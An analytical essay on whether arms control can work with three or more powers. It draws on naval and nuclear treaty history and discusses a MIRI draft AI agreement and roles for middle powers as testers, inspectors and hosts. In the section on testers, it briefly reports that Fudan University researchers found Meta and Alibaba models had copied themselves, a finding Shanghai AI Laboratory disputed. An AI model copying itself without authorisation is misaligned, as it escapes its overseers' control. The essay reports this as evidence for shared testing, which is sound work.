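Suppose three parties have strengths *a*, *b* and *c*, and each must be able to match the other two combined. Then *a* ≥ *b* + *c*, *b* ≥ *a* + *c* and *c* ≥ *a* + *b*. Adding these conditions gives *a* + *b* + *c* ≥ 2 × (*a* + *b* + *c*), which is possible only if all three have nothing. If one party gets 200 and the others get 100 each, the first can match the other two combined, but it is twice as strong as either one alone, so neither is likely to sign.

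Hudson Institute's *The New Nuclear Age* examines this problem for nuclear weapons. New START, a 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, limited each to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. If China also had 1,550, American planners might want another 1,550 to match both rivals combined. Russian planners would probably want the same, and China would not give up its new equality, so the numbers would keep rising.

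Rusten and Melamed (2023), in *The Three-Competitor Future*, agree that the United States cannot have parity with both rivals but think deterrence requires only enough warheads to retaliate after an attack. They find it implausible that even a joint Chinese and Russian strike could prevent retaliation. The Hudson Institute expects retaliation, like parity, to become harder. It assumes that 400 surviving warheads deter one rival and that a force of 1,550 guarantees that 400 survive. Deterring two rivals separately would then take 800 surviving warheads, and arguably an initial force of 3,100.

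Whether AI has the same problem depends on what an agreement limits. If the United States, China and a European-led coalition were each allowed 100 units of compute, China would face two allies with 200 units between them. A ceiling on the size of any single training run would avoid this, because allies that pooled their chips would still be bound by it. However, the side with more chips could still run more copies of its models.

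### Checking and punishing

If each party insists on inspecting every other, two parties need two sets of inspections, three need six and five need twenty. But more inspectors can catch more cheating. If each rival independently has a 50% chance of finding a secret training run, one rival would miss it 50% of the time, and two would both miss it 25% of the time. The gain is smaller if the two rivals are allies that already share intelligence.

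Punishing a violation is harder with three parties than with two, because a country that resumes building weapons in response to one party's cheating also threatens the party that has kept its word. The United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 2019 mainly because Russia had violated it, but some American officials also wanted to match China, which had never joined and had built many missiles of the type the treaty banned.

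A third pole could also discourage cheating, because the other two might work together against a country that cheated. The deterrent works best if the third pole might side with either leader. Most people would expect a European coalition to side with Washington, so its membership would deter China more than the United States.

### The ratios of 1922

The Washington Naval Treaty limited three strong navies at once, setting battleship tonnage at a ratio of 5:5:3 for the United States, Britain and Japan. France and Italy were each allowed about a third of the American figure. Britain and Japan had been allies since 1902, so the United States might have faced a combined 8 with only 5 of its own. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, Britain and Japan gave up their alliance to end American suspicions of collusion. That removed much of the parity problem for the United States.

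Japan had wanted 7 tons for every 10 American ones. Its planners thought an attacking fleet needed about one and a half times the defender's strength. The American fleet would have been 1.43 times as strong as Japan's at 10:7, but it was 1.67 times as strong at 10:6. Japan accepted 10:6 in return for limits on American and British bases in the western Pacific. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* concludes that this left Japan dominant in its own region.

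Many Japanese officers still resented the ratio. *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty* (Asada, 1993) traces their opposition through the 1920s to a violent clash within the navy over the 1930 London treaty. In December 1934, Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty. Its Foreign Office called the ratio "so detrimental to our national prestige" and proposed a low common limit, according to Papers Past's *Naval Treaty Denounced*. Japan's ambassador said the country would discard half its navy to get such a limit.

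The Americans refused. Their chief delegate, Norman Davis, replied in January 1936 that "equal armaments do not insure equal security" (*The Chairman of the American Delegation (Davis) to the Secretary of State*). Britain argued that a country with worldwide duties needed more ships than one that could keep its fleet near home (*Impasse Reached*, Papers Past). Moving to 5:5:5 would have raised Japan's navy from 30% to 50% of the other two combined, and lowered the American navy from 63% to 50% of the British and Japanese navies combined.

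Japan then walked out. In March, the United States, Britain and France signed a weaker treaty that did not limit total tonnage, as Davis told the Senate in *Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis* (1936). He said the old treaty had collapsed because it was too rigid.

The Washington Naval Treaty's ratio lasted fourteen years, so a strong state can accept a lower limit if it gets something in return. Japan left partly because it wanted freedom to expand after invading Manchuria in 1931. But the treaty also gave a rising power no agreed way to improve its position, and a growing third pole in AI would probably want one.

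### British and French missiles

American and Soviet negotiators left British and French nuclear forces out of their agreements, and Moscow repeatedly asked for compensation for them. In 1972 the superpowers agreed to limit submarine missile launchers to 950 for the Soviet Union and 710 for the United States. The Soviet Union also claimed the right to build more submarines if America's NATO allies did (Aerospace Corporation, 2021). Washington did not accept the claim.

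The dispute came up again in talks on medium-range missiles. In December 1982 the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, offered to cut the SS-20 missiles aimed at Western Europe from 250 to about 162, the number of British and French missiles, according to Time's *Playing Nuclear Poker*. That would have given the Soviet Union parity only if the United States had no such missiles in Europe. If the United States had also deployed 162, the Soviet Union would have faced 324.

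According to Time's *A Soviet Walkout*, Soviet negotiators offered in November 1983 to set aside their demand over British and French forces for a time, but the talks broke down. Before the Reykjavik summit of 1986, the adviser Anatoly Chernyaev urged Mikhail Gorbachev to set those forces aside, according to Hoover Press. When the summit failed, Soviet spokesmen threatened to revive the demand, according to *Reykjavik and European Security*. The INF Treaty of 1987 eliminated a whole class of American and Soviet missiles without limiting British or French forces.

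Moscow could make this concession because each superpower had built more than 20,000 warheads, while Britain and France had a few hundred each. The Quincy Institute notes that the countries outside these agreements kept forces too small to encroach on the superpowers' limits. A coalition with an AI model only slightly weaker than those of the United States and China would be much harder to ignore, especially if it was catching up.

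### China and the end of New START

China's nuclear arsenal has also grown, from roughly 200 warheads in 2020 to about 600, and could reach 1,000 by 2030, according to Pentagon figures in Brookings' *The limits of nuclear arithmetic in a tripolar age*. New START expired on 5 February 2026. The next day an American under secretary of state complained that it had covered "exactly zero Chinese nuclear weapons" (DiNanno 2026, *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*).

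The United States wanted a new nuclear agreement that included China. China refused to join talks "at this stage" because its forces were on a "totally different scale", according to Ahram Online's *China says it will not join nuclear talks 'at this stage'*. Russia suggested adding Britain and France, as eNCA's *US urges new three-way nuclear deal with Russia and China* reported. Brookings explains that these positions are hard to reconcile because Washington cannot let Russia and China each match its forces, and those two would not accept a combined total below the American one.

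China's build-up does not fully explain why the treaty ended without a replacement. Russia had suspended its participation in 2023, and DiNanno also complained about thousands of shorter-range Russian weapons that the treaty did not cover. President Putin proposed keeping the warhead limits for another year, but President Trump did not follow up. American and Russian negotiators agreed that new talks should start quickly (Isachenkov and Keaten 2026, *Trump administration accuses China of secret nuclear tests*). The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026) found no active negotiations that month.

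Starting with two parties is one way to avoid the problem. The German research institute IFSH (2020) published the views of three experts, from Washington, Moscow and Beijing, and none ruled this out. Rusten and Melamed wanted the United States and Russia to keep the limit of 1,550 deployed strategic warheads for another decade and bring China in later. The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START Requires A More Coherent Approach* recommends separate American talks with Beijing. Brookings proposes that countries exchange data and announce rough benchmarks instead of binding caps, which would leave every country free to exceed the benchmarks.

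Low limits also make it easier for newcomers to catch up. Hudson Institute worries that India or Pakistan might think they could match a limit of 1,550 warheads, and suggests that the three largest powers could discourage them by each building up to perhaps 6,000. That would keep the group small but defeat most of the purpose of arms control.

### Neutral states and the test ban

The Eighteen Nation Committee on Disarmament, which began meeting in Geneva in 1962, had eight non-aligned members: Brazil, Burma, Egypt, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria and Sweden. The Americans and Soviets were deadlocked over a ban on nuclear tests because the Americans wanted inspectors on Soviet territory and the Soviets regarded them as spies. In April the eight proposed a compromise. Existing seismic stations would watch for explosions, international scientists would judge suspicious tremors, and a country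 under suspicion could invite the scientists to visit.

Both superpowers accepted this as a basis for talks, but Moscow took the visits to be voluntary and Washington wanted them compulsory. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where they did not need inspectors. Underground tests continued. The eight were not at the final talks in Moscow, but they later helped to get the nuclear powers' promise to negotiate disarmament into the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

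To verify a ban on underground nuclear tests, scientists had to distinguish explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, while an earthquake comes from rock slipping along a fault and usually produces stronger surface waves for its size. In 1976 Sweden persuaded the Geneva committee to set up a Group of Scientific Experts, which Swedish scientists chaired. The group ran international trials of data exchange in 1984, 1991 and from 1995. The last trial became the prototype for the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's monitoring network, which is planned to include 170 seismic stations.

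The group had worked for almost 18 years before governments began negotiating that treaty in 1994, after the Cold War. The treaty has not entered into force, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it. The network has not ended arguments about small explosions either. DiNanno accused China of testing a weapon on 22 June 2020 and hiding the test by decoupling, which typically means exploding a bomb in a large cavity that muffles the shock. Neutral scientists made a ban easier to verify, but they had little influence on when the nuclear powers wanted one.

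### MIRI's draft agreement

The draft that Scher and colleagues wrote for MIRI also starts with the United States and China, which would form an Executive Council and could later admit other states with significant power or particular leverage over AI. A technical body would track chips and coordinate inspections, but either the United States or China could veto its decisions.

The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Members would have 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) into declared facilities. Non-members could not get AI chips. Taiwan could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear plants.

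A third pole that joined on these terms would no longer be a separate pole, since it could not train even a medium-sized model without American and Chinese consent. But the United States and China would also need its cooperation, because a fairly small public laboratory could break the agreement many times over. The computing time promised to the European Future AI Initiative, for example, could be enough for roughly 140 training runs a year at the draft's ceiling.

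This gives middle powers a reason to ask for a seat on the council, but each new seat makes decisions harder because the council acts by consensus. If each member independently had an 80% chance of supporting a proposal, a council of two would reach consensus 64% of the time, a council of three 51% and a council of five 33%. Scher and colleagues want to keep the council small so that it can adapt quickly. They would let selected states join its debates and see sensitive information, but not vote. Japan had a stronger position in the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, which it joined as a full party.

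### Testers, inspectors and hosts

Middle powers could also take part without a frontier model. The Astralis Foundation, which offered about $10 million for work on middle powers, sees roles for them as independent evaluators and neutral verifiers. It cites Singapore, which brought American and Chinese researchers together on a shared safety research agenda.

Testing would be especially useful if an agreement depended on what a model can do. Bello (2026) reports in *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI* that by October signatories from 29 countries had backed the Finnish and Norwegian call for control of frontier AI, up from about 20 in September. But Bello notes that states have not agreed on the capability thresholds the call relies on. Even testers in the same country can disagree. Researchers at Fudan University found that models from Meta and Alibaba had crossed a red line by copying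 themselves, while Shanghai AI Laboratory tested the same models and found that none had. Neutral scientists could help by developing a common test, much as the Swedish-led group did for seismic data.

Inspecting AI from outside is harder than detecting nuclear tests. An underground explosion shakes seismometers in other countries, so Swedish scientists could study Soviet tests without Soviet permission. A training run sends out no comparable signal. Satellites can find a large data centre and its power supply, but Scher and colleagues think inspectors need physical access to the chips to know what is running on them. Neutral inspectors could therefore work only where Washington and Beijing admitted them. They also could not test a model that a company kept secret for its own research.

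Few middle powers would look neutral to both the United States and China. In *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?*, Capri (2026) wants middle powers to build shared evaluation systems, but expects alliances and distrust of Beijing to align most of them with Silicon Valley first. China would probably accept inspectors from Singapore or Brazil more readily than from Japan. Both countries might accept a mixed team if each trusted some of its members.

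Hosting requires much less expertise. Geneva hosted the disarmament talks, and Vienna hosts the test-ban organisation. A neutral country could also host data centres where American and Chinese inspectors watched the same chips, though its government could then seize the chips.

### Joining, holding out or mediating

| Step | Third pole that joins | Third pole that holds out | Middle power that mediates |
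|---|---|---|---|
| Setting limits | Wants protection against both leaders together | Makes the leaders reluctant to stop | Can suggest compromises |
| Verification | Opens its data centres and may inspect theirs | Leaves the leaders to rely on spying | Can supply tests and inspectors, if both leaders agree |
| Breach | Can help punish a cheat, or protect it | Faces sanctions, or causes the leaders to resume | Can establish the facts but impose little |
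| Newcomers | May block them to protect its own position | Gives others an example of staying out | Can reassure states that distrust both leaders |

A third pole would do the most damage to arms control if it refused to join an agreement. If only the United States and China stopped AI development, a coalition four months behind could catch up in about four months, far sooner than the couple of years that Scher and colleagues allow for the next closest developer. The leaders could cut off the chip supply of a coalition that relied on American chips, but a true third pole could build without their consent. They would have to bring it into the agreement before they stopped, or threaten it with sanctions or force.

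If a third pole joined, the agreement would be harder to negotiate but probably more durable, since fewer capable developers would remain outside it. Middle powers may not need to build a frontier model to influence the agreement. The MIRI draft allows council seats for states with particular leverage, so the Netherlands could ask for one because of ASML.

Building a frontier model would also make it harder for a country to mediate. Sweden kept the option of building nuclear weapons open for several years while it mediated in Geneva, so some frontier research need not disqualify a country. But Washington and Beijing would find it hard to trust inspectors from a government that was trying to overtake them, because any inspection that slowed them would help that government catch up.
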